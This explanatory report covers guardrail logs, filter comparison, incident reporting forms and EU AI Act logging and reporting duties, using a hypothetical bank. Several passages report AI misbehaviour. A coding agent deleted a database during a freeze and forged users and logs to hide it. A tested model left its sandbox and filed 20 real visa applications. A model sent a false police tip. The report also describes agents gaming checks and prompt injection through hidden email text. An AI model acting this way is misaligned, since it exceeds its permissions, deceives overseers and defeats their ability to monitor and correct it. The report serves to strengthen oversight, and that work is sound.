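A vendor's classifier often makes the decisions and also supplies the figures customers use to judge it. In the earlier example, Filter B missed 300 of 1,000 violations. If the bank used B again, at the same threshold, to grade the messages that got through, it would find no violations, however many B had missed.

Medical researchers call a related problem incorporation bias. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes this as a test contributing to the standard used to assess it. It happened on a large scale with Perspective, a toxicity classifier that developers used both to filter training data and to grade the models trained on it. Perspective tends to flag harmless text about gay people and text in African-American English, so the filtering removed too much of both. The grades couldn't reveal this because they came from the same classifier.

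Vendors can mismeasure safety in good faith, but they also have a commercial reason to choose tests that make their products look good. *AgentTrust* (2026), whose team built both a safety system and its benchmark, calls the problem "self-refereeing". The team kept the product free of rules written for the benchmark's made-up websites, added 630 scenarios in categories that its first benchmark didn't cover, and published all the labels so that others could dispute them. Publishing the labels is probably the strongest safeguard, since the others still depend on the team's own choices.

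It is less clear how much bias comes from using a different model made by the same company. *aipsy-judge* (2026) argues that a grader trained by the same vendor has the same blind spots, though that paper also promotes its own independent grader. *AURA-Eval* (2026) tested the effect with a panel of three AI judges. For four models, it replaced the judge from the model's own vendor with one from DeepSeek and regraded 250 samples. The share rated safe moved by at most 2.0 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically detectable. However, the other two judges stayed the same each time, and a test on 250 samples could easily miss a difference of a few points. The bank should worry most about using the same classifier for both jobs.

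*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators have full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and have no significant commercial ties or payments that depend on the result. By that standard, a consultancy that earns commission on a filter shouldn't test it for the bank.

### Who writes the common standard

A common standard could move the bank's dependence from a vendor to whoever writes the standard. Proposal 5098 took its example rule from Agent Threat Rules, an open ruleset, and named that ruleset as a prototype. A commenter, luckyPipewrench, objected that this would make one ruleset "look privileged" before anyone had accepted the fields. eeee2345 agreed to use general descriptions instead, such as "open community rulesets".

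The objection has some merit because developers copy examples. But reviewers need real products to test a format against, and removing product names doesn't remove a bias in the permitted values. A fifth action, `redacted`, was considered for the proposal but left out because a longer list might fragment across vendors. The format therefore suits products that block attacks but gives those that mask phone numbers no accurate value to report.

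Reviewers of pull request 3233 had a similar debate over listing three cloud vendors as known values. For the field that names a model's provider, OpenTelemetry requires everyone to use the listed value if one applies, and allows custom values otherwise. If the same rule applied to guardrails, each listed vendor would have one spelling everywhere, while a small vendor left off the list might appear under several spellings, with its counts split between them. Dropping the list would expose every vendor to this problem. A better answer might be a register outside the standard that any vendor can join by publishing a stable name and documentation. Proposal 5098 suggested something similar for rulesets.

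Companies that ship early, as Microsoft has, also shape the standard, regardless of its text. Kube Agentic Networking, a group in the community around Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, is proposing its own fields. Its *0033 Observability* has one field for the action, `allow` or `deny`, and another for whether the check itself succeeded. The second field would distinguish an outage from a clean result, but the first has no value for masking either.

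### What vendor-specific detail is good for

Vendors' own categories can preserve distinctions that a shared list would lose. *LionGuard 2* (2025), a moderation system for Singapore, maps other guardrails' categories to its own. OpenAI separates sexual content from sexual content involving minors, but LionGuard 2 maps both to the same category and level. An investigator would need to know which one a record refers to. Another guardrail in the comparison has a category for promoting extremism, which has no match in LionGuard 2.

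Customers also differ in what they want filters to catch. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave Llama Guard the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard often missed insults that the policy defined as rude, while Llama 4, a general model from the same family, followed the policy correctly. If customers compared products by the categories in a common reporting format, vendors would have a reason to train their filters on those categories, though the format wouldn't force them to.

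Measures of safety also need to be updated quickly, because slurs and coded language change. Hartmann and colleagues accept that Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective, but object to the missing version numbers. A vendor can add a category in a week, whereas pull request 3233 seems to have gone a year without being adopted. A standard limited to categories that every vendor offers would also have to leave out self-harm, which Bedrock's content filters don't cover.

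### A small core with named extensions

The usual compromise is a small set of common fields, plus extra fields under each vendor's name. OpenTelemetry works this way for model calls. If the provider field contains `aws.bedrock`, a reader can expect extra fields that begin with `aws.bedrock`. For guardrails, the common fields could be the time, what the filter inspected, whether the check ran, the verdict, the enforcement, and the filter's name and version. The table lists questions the bank might ask after using two filters and shows whether these fields are enough to answer them.

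| Question | Core only | Core and extensions |
|---|---|---|
| How many prompts did guardrails block? | Yes | Yes |
| How often did a check fail to run? | Yes | Yes |
| How many blocks concerned self-harm? | No | Only for filters that check for it |
| Are threats becoming more severe? | No | Only within one filter and version, if it grades severity |

The compromise works for the first two questions, which are important for running a service. Even the first can't yet be answered across current products, because Microsoft and NVIDIA record a block in different fields. Microsoft also stores each finding in an event called `microsoft.security.finding`, so software that ignores Microsoft's private events would show that a guardrail had denied something but not the category.

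OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations* states that the OpenAI fields "extend and override" the general ones. Allowing overrides would be risky in a common format for guardrail reports. If a vendor could redefine "deny" to include messages that it only flagged, anyone reading only the core fields would count too many blocks and have no way to notice. Extensions should be able to add fields but never change what a core field means.

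Vendors might also put everything useful in their extensions and leave the core nearly empty. The bank can check for this by deleting the extension fields from a copy of a month's records and seeing whether it can still calculate the block rate correctly. To avoid being locked in to one vendor despite the standard, it should build its alerts on core fields where it can and use the extensions mainly for investigations.

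### How to change filters

The bank should run the new filter in detection-only mode alongside the old one before the old contract ends. Both filters have to receive the original message, because if the old one blocks or masks it first, the new one won't receive what the customer wrote. The bank also needs to settle whether it may send customers' messages to a second vendor.

Suppose the bank is replacing Filter A with Filter B from the earlier example. A month of the same traffic might look like this, with invented figures for the overlap.

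| | Requests | Real violations |
|---|---|---|
| Both block | 900 | 650 |
| Only A blocks | 9,990 | 250 |
| Only B blocks | 799 | 50 |
| Neither blocks | 988,311 | 50 |

The filters agree on 98.92% of requests, but that figure is nearly meaningless because both let almost everything through. Two filters that blocked the same numbers of messages at random would agree on 98.74%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

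```text
kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement)
        / (1 − chance agreement)
      = (0.9892 − 0.9874) / (1 − 0.9874)
      ≈ 0.14
```

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared three open guardrail models of similar size on 308,308 sentences from the web. It measured their agreement by kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.60, but Llama Guard had only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. The models also flagged different kinds of content. Among sentences that four older filters had passed, 69% of Llama Guard's flags concerned intellectual property or privacy, while 75% of MD-Judge's concerned toxicity and the way text represents people. A company that replaced one of these models with the other could report a different safety problem even if its traffic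 had not changed.

At first, the bank doesn't know the last column of its table, so people have to read messages on which the filters disagreed. They might label 400 that only A blocked and 400 that only B blocked, without knowing which filter blocked each one. They would find about 10 real violations in A's group, which scales up to roughly 250 among the 9,990, with a typical sampling error of about 80 in either direction. The bank would learn that B misses some threats that A caught, and could read those messages before deciding on B's threshold.

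Reviewers will disagree with each other too. Stranisci and colleagues had two people label 500 sentences, chosen to include many on which the systems disagreed. The two agreed 85% of the time and would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. The sample favoured hard cases, and deciding whether to remove a web page differs from deciding whether a bank should answer a message, so the 91.3% isn't a general error rate. The disagreement between the two reviewers suggests having a third person settle disputed labels.

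Reading the messages on which the filters disagree can't reveal the 50 violations that both missed, and a random sample of the other 988,311 messages would almost never include one. To measure such misses, the bank needs to run both filters on a fixed test set with known violations. People should label the test set, because labels from A would only measure how closely B imitates A, including A's mistakes.

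The bank should store the result for every test message and the version of each filter so that it can recalculate totals later. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026) recommends similar records after examining a safety leaderboard for AI models that control robots. The organisers had revised the scoring software, but nobody had rescored 26 of the 30 entries, so the leaderboard was comparing scores from different versions of the software.

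The bank's charts should show A and B as separate lines, with both visible for the month they overlapped. A single line would show blocks falling by 84%, from 10,890 to 1,699, even though the customers and their messages were the same. Scaling A's old figures down to match B's doesn't fix this, because the ratio between the two totals changes with the number of violations. The ratio was 0.156 that month but would be 0.204 if violations doubled, which would make the converted figure 23% too low.

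The last step is to run the old filter on the test set once more before access ends. Hartmann and colleagues did this for Perspective and released scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, with identifiers in place of the texts. The bank could do the same if its test set contained customers' messages.

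## Deciding when a filter decision belongs in an incident report

Whichever filter the bank chooses, most blocks will need only an entry in the bank's own logs. For example, the filter might stop a message in which a customer swears at the chatbot. But at 2,000 blocks a month, the bank needs a way to find the few that belong in an incident report. Public incident databases offer limited help because they define incidents differently and get their cases mainly from news stories and public submissions.

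### What the incident databases count

According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, so it covers near misses and disputed cases. The OECD's monitor defines incidents more narrowly, requiring actual harm, for example to someone's health, rights or property. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) explain in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* that events that could plausibly lead to such harm are classed separately as hazards. AIAAIC, a repository of AI incidents and controversies, includes potential harm, but only if the event has become public. MIT's AI Incident Tracker sorts incidents by cause (a person or an AI, on purpose or by accident, before or after release) and into seven areas of risk.

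The bank customer's threat probably doesn't fit any of these definitions. The danger to the branch manager came from the customer, who merely typed the threat into the chatbot. The AI would be involved in the harm only if it contributed something, such as telling the customer when the manager finishes work. A blocked message may therefore justify a call to the police without being a near miss for the AI.

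How the databases collect cases also affects which cases they contain. When Perset and colleagues wrote, the OECD's monitor took its cases from reputable news outlets, with public submissions planned for later. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC already accept submissions, and the AI Incident Database ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more submissions. But a guardrail that works seldom produces a news story. Suppose guardrails across the banking industry stop 990 harmful actions and miss 10, and newspapers report five of the 10. A database built from the news would contain five incidents, all of them guardrail failures, even though the guardrails had stopped 99% of the harmful actions.

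In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) used public accounts of 52 incidents from March 2016 to January 2026 to judge whether safeguards outside the model could have stopped each one. They concluded that such safeguards could have fully prevented 40 and reduced the harm in 11. They attributed the remaining case, which involved CICERO, Meta's AI for playing the board game Diplomacy, mainly to the model's own goals.

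These judgments were made in hindsight, in a paper that argues for more safeguards. Naming a check that would have stopped a known failure is much easier than running that check on every action without blocking thousands of harmless ones. The categories also don't separate companies that had no relevant guardrail from companies whose guardrail failed. Incident reports could supply that information if the forms had a field for it.

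### Whether the forms ask about guardrails

The OECD's common reporting framework, by Perset and colleagues, is the most obvious starting point for a shared form. They began with 88 possible criteria from four sources: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's own monitor, its scheme for classifying AI systems, and its portal for product recalls. They kept the 10 criteria that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 to fill gaps.

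Only seven of the 29 fields are mandatory: the title, a description, how the AI relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The date and the AI system's name and version are optional, but a report without them would be very hard to match to a guardrail log.

None of the 29 criteria covers which safeguard fired or failed. The closest option is "failure to act", a possible answer to the question about how the AI relates to the incident. It applies when an AI system doesn't detect or respond to a problem it was supposed to handle, such as when a fraud detector misses suspicious transactions. A guardrail that missed something would fit if it was an AI classifier. A guardrail that worked could appear only in the description or under an optional question about actions taken, where the submitter can choose "prevention" or "mitigation".

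Dixon and Frase (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, propose different components for mandatory reports. Sidhu and colleagues summarise these as the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, who was affected, and the surrounding context. Dixon and Frase also want the technical documents that developers publish about their models, and want reporters to assess whether the harm can be repaired. The bank could put a guardrail's name and version under technical data, but none of the components is specifically about safeguards.

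Sidhu and colleagues' own template comes closer, with an optional text box for known limitations and safety measures. But its checklist of contributing factors, which includes data, the model, user behaviour and governance, has no option for a failed safeguard. Someone counting how many of 1,000 reports involved a filter timeout would have to read every text box.

A single extra field with five possible values would fix this. Each value points to a different repair.

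| Guardrail outcome | What happened | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No guardrail covered the action | Add one |
| Did not run | The check timed out or was offline | Change what happens when a check fails |
| Missed | The guardrail checked the action and allowed it | Change the rule, threshold or filter |
| Not enforced | The guardrail objected, but the application went ahead | Turn on enforcement |
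| Stopped | The guardrail prevented the action | Find out why the AI attempted it |

The OECD framework allows this, since Perset and colleagues expect other reporting systems to adjust it. Researchers could also use the field to replace some of Ng and colleagues' hindsight judgments with counts, though only for reported incidents.

Every form should copy the way Sidhu and colleagues' template records dates. Reporters must enter separately when the incident started, when someone detected it and when the system returned to normal, and mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. They can often use a guardrail log to replace an estimated start date with a known one.

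### When one interception is enough

Some systems file a report after a single guardrail decision. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that supervises an AI agent doing hospital coordination, such as arranging a patient's move to a nursing facility. The system can approve each action the agent proposes, send it back for revision, veto it or escalate it to a person. In the paper's worked example, the agent tries to send a referral without a required screening form and the system sends it back, which is routine and doesn't need a safety report.

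A high-severity veto or escalation can produce a safety-event report. The system's circuit breaker, which automatically reduces what the agent may do without human approval, can also produce one. The report includes the reason for the interception, the policies that applied and their versions, a short summary, and what a person should do next. It contains hashes (digital fingerprints) instead of the patient's records, so an investigator with access to the original records can confirm that nobody has changed them. In the sample report, sharing outside the hospital is switched off.

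This is a good model for the content of a report, because it names the rule and version without exposing the patient. There is less evidence about how many reports it would produce. Wu and colleagues inserted faults into proposed actions, such as a made-up policy number or out-of-date patient information. The check meant to catch each fault did so for 91.1% of 1,000 faults based on synthetic patients and 87.4% of 500 based on real hospital records. But no action in the tests reached approval, partly because the test records lacked required forms. A hospital therefore can't use these results to estimate how many safety reports to expect on an ordinary day, and nobody has yet used the system in live care.

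The bank's filters are also less reliable than a check for a missing form. If each of Filter A's 10,890 monthly blocks in the earlier comparison became a report that took ten minutes to review, the reviews would take 1,815 hours a month. That would require about 11 full-time employees, who would spend most of their time reading harmless messages.

### From a block to a cluster, a near miss or an incident

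A more practical approach is to escalate in steps.

| Step | Trigger | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Any guardrail intervention | Keeps the record |
| Cluster | An unusual number of blocks by one rule, or a sudden stop in blocks | Has someone read the cases the same day |
| Near miss | The AI would probably have contributed to harm if the guardrail hadn't stopped it | Writes an internal report and looks for similar actions that got through |
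| Incident | The AI caused or contributed to harm | Writes a full report and checks its legal duties |

A few events should skip the cluster step. One is a blocked attempt by the bank's agent to make a large transfer nobody requested, since a second attempt might succeed. Another is any important action that went ahead after its guardrail failed to run.

The hard part is deciding what counts as unusual. Suppose one rule blocks the agent's actions in six conversations a month on average, or 0.2 a day. If the blocks are unrelated, the chance of three or more in one day follows from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events coincide:

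```text
chance = 1 − e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2 + 0.2²/2)
       ≈ 0.00115, or about one day in 870
```

Three in a day is therefore a sensible trigger for that rule. If the bank has 50 rules like it, chance alone will produce a false cluster about every 17 days, which is a tolerable addition to the reading. But the same trigger would be useless for a filter that blocks 60 messages a day for swearing. That total typically varies by about eight by chance, so a trigger of around 85 would be more reasonable.

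The bank should count conversations rather than blocks, because one annoyed customer might send the same message ten times. It also needs to watch for a single problem spread across several rules, such as three filters each blocking one attempt to access the same account.

A drop to zero in the number of blocks can be as informative as a rise. ClinGuard raises an alarm if it starts approving everything when the policy hasn't changed recently, because the agent may have learned to pass the checks without doing the work properly. If the bank's swearing filter suddenly blocks nothing, it is more likely that the filter has broken.

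Sidhu and colleagues' monitoring guidelines would help keep these triggers reliable. They recommend setting limits for false alarms and missed problems in advance, and reviewing the triggers at regular intervals and after any major change, such as a new safety filter. Staff can merge duplicate alerts, but the software must never hide a serious alert or a new kind of problem. The guidelines also call for recording each adjustment. Without a record, a manager tired of alerts could raise the trigger from three to 30, which would make the bank appear safer.

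Reviewers then have to decide whether a cluster contains near misses. They should first check whether the guardrail was right, since it may have misread 20 customers asking how to "kill" a standing order. If it was right, they can ask what would have happened without it. An email to the wrong person would have gone out, while a large transfer might still have needed an employee's approval. The second case is less urgent, but it is still worth finding out why the agent attempted the transfer.

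Once reviewers find a near miss, they should search for similar actions that the guardrail allowed. If the guardrail catches 70% of such actions and has blocked seven, about three others probably got through. This search connects guardrail records to actual incidents, but reviewers can do it only if the bank has kept records of allowed actions.

Some incidents involve no block. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and a tribunal held the airline responsible. A filter for violence or hate would not have flagged that answer. Complaints from customers and staff must therefore be able to start an investigation at any step. Yan and colleagues' study of cloud services showed that people often report incidents that automated monitors don't. Yet Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety policies of 11 AI developers and found that only six explicitly described a reporting channel.

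### A filled-in report

Suppose the bank's agent emails account statements when customers ask for them. A guardrail blocks any email sent to an address that isn't in the account holder's file. On 9 November, after an update to the model, the agent begins to confuse customers with the same name.

At 13:10, the guardrail blocks an email that would have sent one customer's statement to another. The third such block, at 13:50, triggers an alert, but nobody reads it then. At 15:05 and 15:20, the guardrail can't reach the customer files in time. The bank has set it to let emails through when that happens, so two statements go to the wrong people. At 16:40, an employee reads the alert and turns off the agent's access to email. By then the guardrail has blocked seven statements.

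The employee would probably conclude at first that the guardrail had worked, because the cluster contains seven correct blocks. The employee discovers the two leaks only after searching for similar emails and finding two with the result "did not run". If the bank's log had left out checks that did not run, the bank would have recorded seven near misses and learned about the leaks later, when a customer complained.

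The report could use the OECD's seven mandatory criteria and add the rest.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | AI agent emailed two bank statements to the wrong customers |
| Description | The agent confused customers with the same name and tried to send nine statements to the wrong people |
| How the AI relates to the incident | Direct cause |
| Submitter | The bank's incident team, as deployer |
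| Supporting material | Nine trace identifiers and the guardrail log, with customers' details removed |
| Severity | Incident |
| Type of harm | Human or fundamental rights (privacy) |
| *Added:* system | Statement agent, with the model version before and after the update |
| *Added:* guardrail | Recipient check, version 4 |
| *Added:* guardrail outcome | Stopped: 7. Did not run: 2 |
| *Added:* times | Started 13:10, alert 13:50, first leak 15:05, detected 16:40 (all known) |
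| *Added:* action taken | Email access off; emails no longer go out when the check can't run |

Without the added fields, a reader would learn only that an AI agent had leaked two statements. Another bank could use the fields to see that it should check what its own guardrails do during an outage, and that a faster response would have prevented both leaks, since the alert came 75 minutes before the first one.

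Sidhu and colleagues list whether a repeated failure is one incident or many as an open problem in the field. In this case, the bank should file one report, because the failures had one cause, and should state that there were nine failures and two leaks. Nine reports would make one software fault look like nine, and a report that mentioned only the leaks would hide how often the agent had gone wrong.

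### When nobody told the agent to act

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which covers a kind of event that the older definitions handle poorly. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, though it may also apply to companies that use them. Its ten practices include technical controls, monitoring, preserving evidence, shutting an agent down, and informing the government and the public.

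The guidance uses the term "control incident" for significant "uninstructed" behaviour by an agent that undermines the limits set by its operator. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the agent is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. An incident can be both. A control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

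This puts prompt injection in a different class. Suppose the bank's agent reads an email with hidden text that tells it to forward a customer's statement, and it obeys. That isn't primarily a control incident, because an attacker directed the action. If the agent forwards the statement without any such instruction, it might be one. The customer's statement leaks in both cases, but the bank would need to block hidden instructions in the first case and restrict or retrain the agent in the second.

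Guardrail records can help show whether an attacker directed the agent to send the email or the agent acted on its own. If a prompt injection detector raised a finding just before the agent sent it, an attacker was probably responsible. The absence of a finding is much weaker evidence that the agent acted on its own, because the detector may have missed the attack. To establish that nobody directed the agent, investigators need everything it read, including web pages and the results of its tool calls. A log that omits message text to protect customers' privacy won't contain that material.

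The records also have to be out of the agent's reach. Ng and colleagues cite a coding agent that deleted a database during a freeze on changes, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs that hid the deletion.

A 2026 case shows how little an ordinary content filter might record. Hoefer describes a test in which one of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the events to the government.

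A filter for violence, hate or self-harm would find nothing to block in a visa application. At best, its log would contain 20 checks marked "allow". The procedure for finding clusters wouldn't help either, because there would be no blocks to count. A guardrail on tool calls with a list of permitted websites would have blocked the first submission and recorded the address, which would have been enough for someone to see that the model had left the test.

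Even without such a guardrail, a full trace of the tool calls would show the practice page failing and the model opening the government's site and submitting the form. The bank should therefore set some triggers on actions as well as on blocks. A person should probably review the agent's first form submission to an unfamiliar website.

In another case Anthropic disclosed, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A content filter might have flagged the tip as describing a crime, but it couldn't have determined that the tip was false. Here too, the useful signal was that a model under test had contacted the police. The police criticised the delay of about two months, which a trigger on outside contacts could have shortened to a day.

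The definitions would classify these events and the bank's examples differently. The table gives a plausible reading of each.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD | NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's threat, blocked | No | No | No |
| Seven misdirected statements, blocked | Near harm | Hazard | Near miss, if a leak would be significant enough |
| Two misdirected statements, sent | Harm | Incident | Control incident, if significant enough |
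| Statement sent because of a prompt injection | Harm | Incident | Cybersecurity incident |
| Visa applications | Possibly near harm | Possibly a hazard | Control incident |

The last row shows why the agencies wanted a new category. The visa applications seem to have harmed nobody, so a definition based on harm makes them look minor. They matter because a model left its test environment and used a live government website, and a more capable model might do something worse. Hoefer also thinks the applications look much like a control incident.

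The second row is the most relevant to guardrails. According to Hoefer, the agencies define a control near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. A successful block can meet that definition, so the bank might have something worth reporting even when its guardrails worked.

### Whether to share near misses

The best argument for sharing near misses is that they are far more common than accidents. One bank might see its agent confuse customers' names once and treat the error as an oddity. If five banks that use the same model report the error in the same week, the model's developer can identify a fault and fix it, possibly before any customer's statement leaks. Hoefer adds that a body of reports could show which safeguards catch which failures, and which alarming behaviour rarely leads to harm.

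Hoefer reports that GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recommends extending reporting rules to near misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports. Dixon and Frase would make reporting mandatory for all incidents and near misses, however minor. Sidhu and colleagues also cite the argument that some harms look trivial individually but become serious in total. The October guidance creates channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

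The reporting burden depends almost entirely on what counts as a near miss. If 40 banks used Filter A and reported every block, the authorities would receive 435,600 reports a month, of which 36,000 would concern real violations. Many of those violations would be swearing and insults from customers, which provide little information about the AI. Hardly anybody would read the reports, and a serious one could easily get lost. Requiring a person to confirm each near miss first would remove most of these reports, but it would move the work to the banks, and a small bank may not have anyone to do it.

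Legal exposure is a harder problem. Hoefer points out that a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, all of which would be valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Guardrail records add to the exposure because they are precise. In its own report, the bank states that an alert arrived at 13:50 and that the first statement leaked at 15:05. Those two times would give a lawyer for the affected customers almost all the evidence needed to show that the bank was slow to respond.

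A company that worries about this has an incentive to write vaguely, or to set its triggers so high that few near misses are reported. A vague report could leave out the unread alert, which is among the most useful facts in the bank's example. Some legal protection for near-miss reports would encourage candour, but it should be narrow. The two customers whose statements leaked have a legitimate claim, and the bank shouldn't be able to weaken it by filing a report.

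In the meantime, the bank could share a reduced version. Other banks need to know that an agent confused customers with the same name after a model update, that a recipient check stopped seven emails and failed to run for two, and that an alert went unread for almost three hours. They don't need the date, the customers' details or the bank's name. Leaving these out reduces the bank's exposure but doesn't remove it, because a court might still order the bank to produce the full log. It would also be sensible to share most near misses as monthly totals by cause and guardrail outcome, and to keep individual reports for failures that others might not have seen.

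No standard format for this seems to exist yet. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a meeting in May with more than 400 participants, lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as areas for future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for advanced AI.) The division of responsibilities would matter in the bank's example because the bank chose to let emails through during an outage, but the model's developer shipped the update that made the agent confuse its customers. Each has records that the other would need to explain what happened.

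## Meeting legal duties to log and report

The bank can choose whether to share a near miss, but some laws would require it to keep logs and report certain incidents. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules, while California and New York have narrower laws for companies that train the most advanced models. These duties are recent. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task), according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

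### Which of the bank's systems the AI Act covers

Most of the Act's logging and reporting duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. These include parts of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems used for purposes listed in an annex to the Act, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. A chatbot that helps customers locked out of their accounts isn't on the list, so the Act wouldn't require the bank to log the customer's threat. A loan assistant that assessed applicants would be high-risk.

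The Act puts most duties on the provider, which develops a system, or has one developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A bank that builds a loan assistant on another company's model and then uses it is both a provider and a deployer. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that the Act also covers providers based outside the EU if they sell there.

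The bank would have until 2 December 2027 to comply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk obligations by 16 months for the listed purposes and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for regulated products. One reason given in the official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that the technical standards that would help providers comply were late.

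### What the bank would have to log

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from a German engineering association, lists three purposes for these logs: finding signs of new risks or major changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it after release, and helping the deployer monitor its use.

Article 12 lists what a log must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those systems must record when each use started and ended, the database they searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. Article 12 has no equivalent list for the loan assistant, and it doesn't mention guardrails, verdicts or thresholds.

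Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, unless other laws set a different period. Banks keep these logs with the records they already hold under financial services law. The Omnibus did not change either article.

Both articles cover only logs under a company's own control. If a filter vendor holds the detailed result and the bank receives only a 403 error, the bank may have little to keep. However, Article 25(4), which the Omnibus reworded, requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The bank could use that agreement to ask for the filter's version, its threshold and a record of failed checks.

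Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after release. Monthly counts of guardrail decisions would help with this. They might show, for example, that checks on the loan assistant's answers found twice as many unsupported statements after a model update.

### Reporting a serious incident in the EU

Article 73 applies when an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. Sidhu and colleagues list these as death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The reporting deadline is two days for infrastructure disruption, 10 for a death and 15 for everything else.

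Under the European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), the provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the body that enforces product rules) in the country where the incident occurred. It must report as soon as it establishes that the AI system caused or probably caused the incident. The final deadline is 15 days from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, learns of the incident.

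A guardrail log could lead to a dispute over when a bank became aware of an incident. Suppose the bank's loan assistant begins to reject applicants because of their nationality, and a bias check flags the first case on 1 March 2028, but nobody reads the alert until 25 March. If awareness began when the employee read the alert, the bank has until 9 April to report the incident. A regulator could argue that the bank was aware from the first alert, in which case the deadline was 16 March.

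Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, notes that a provider can send an incomplete report first and a full one later. The provider must also investigate and take corrective action. But until it has informed the authorities, Article 73 forbids it to alter the system while investigating in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The bank should therefore save the old filter settings before anyone tries new ones.

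The European Commission has drafted guidance and a reporting template for Article 73, and public consultation on them ran from 26 September to 7 November 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* reports that the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction include misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy and downtime. A guardrail that misreads messages or goes offline could fit that description, but the bank would have to report it only if one of the four harms followed. Latham & Watkins describe the template as extensive and warn that failing to report can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

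The start date of this duty is less clear. An online edition of the European Union's *Article 73* still gives 2 August 2026. However, the article binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed their other obligations, so the article will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

The agent that emailed statements to the wrong customers on 9 November isn't high-risk, so Article 73 wouldn't apply to the two leaks. EU data protection law would be more urgent, because it gives a company 72 hours to notify the data protection authority of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

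Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the Commission's template for these reports and notes that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

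If the model behind the loan assistant partly caused the incident, the bank and the model's developer might both have to report it, to different authorities and on different forms. Under Article 73, national authorities pass their reports on to the Commission (European Union, 2024). A shared incident identifier would help the Commission see that the two reports describe the same incident.

### What the two logging standards ask for

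Two unfinished standards would add technical detail to Article 12. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in any AI system, and the European draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on it. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international committee writes the technical specification and CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, maps it to the Act's requirements. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that companies following it meet the legal requirements it covers.

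ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft that went to a vote in November 2025, describes three kinds of trigger for a log entry: ordinary operation (including user requests and software errors), automated monitoring, and human oversight. Automated monitoring would cover many guardrail findings. An entry "can include" the time, the component that produced it, an event code, the data itself and a severity. Because standards use "can" for options and "shall" for requirements, a log without a severity could comply. As in OCSF, the severity rates the event, not the text.

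According to VDE's summary, the logs must mainly describe errors: what failed, whether the system retried, what it did instead, whether it notified the user, and how it recovered. These requirements closely fit the outage on 9 November, when the recipient check couldn't run and the emails went out anyway. They fit the seven correct blocks less well because the software was working.

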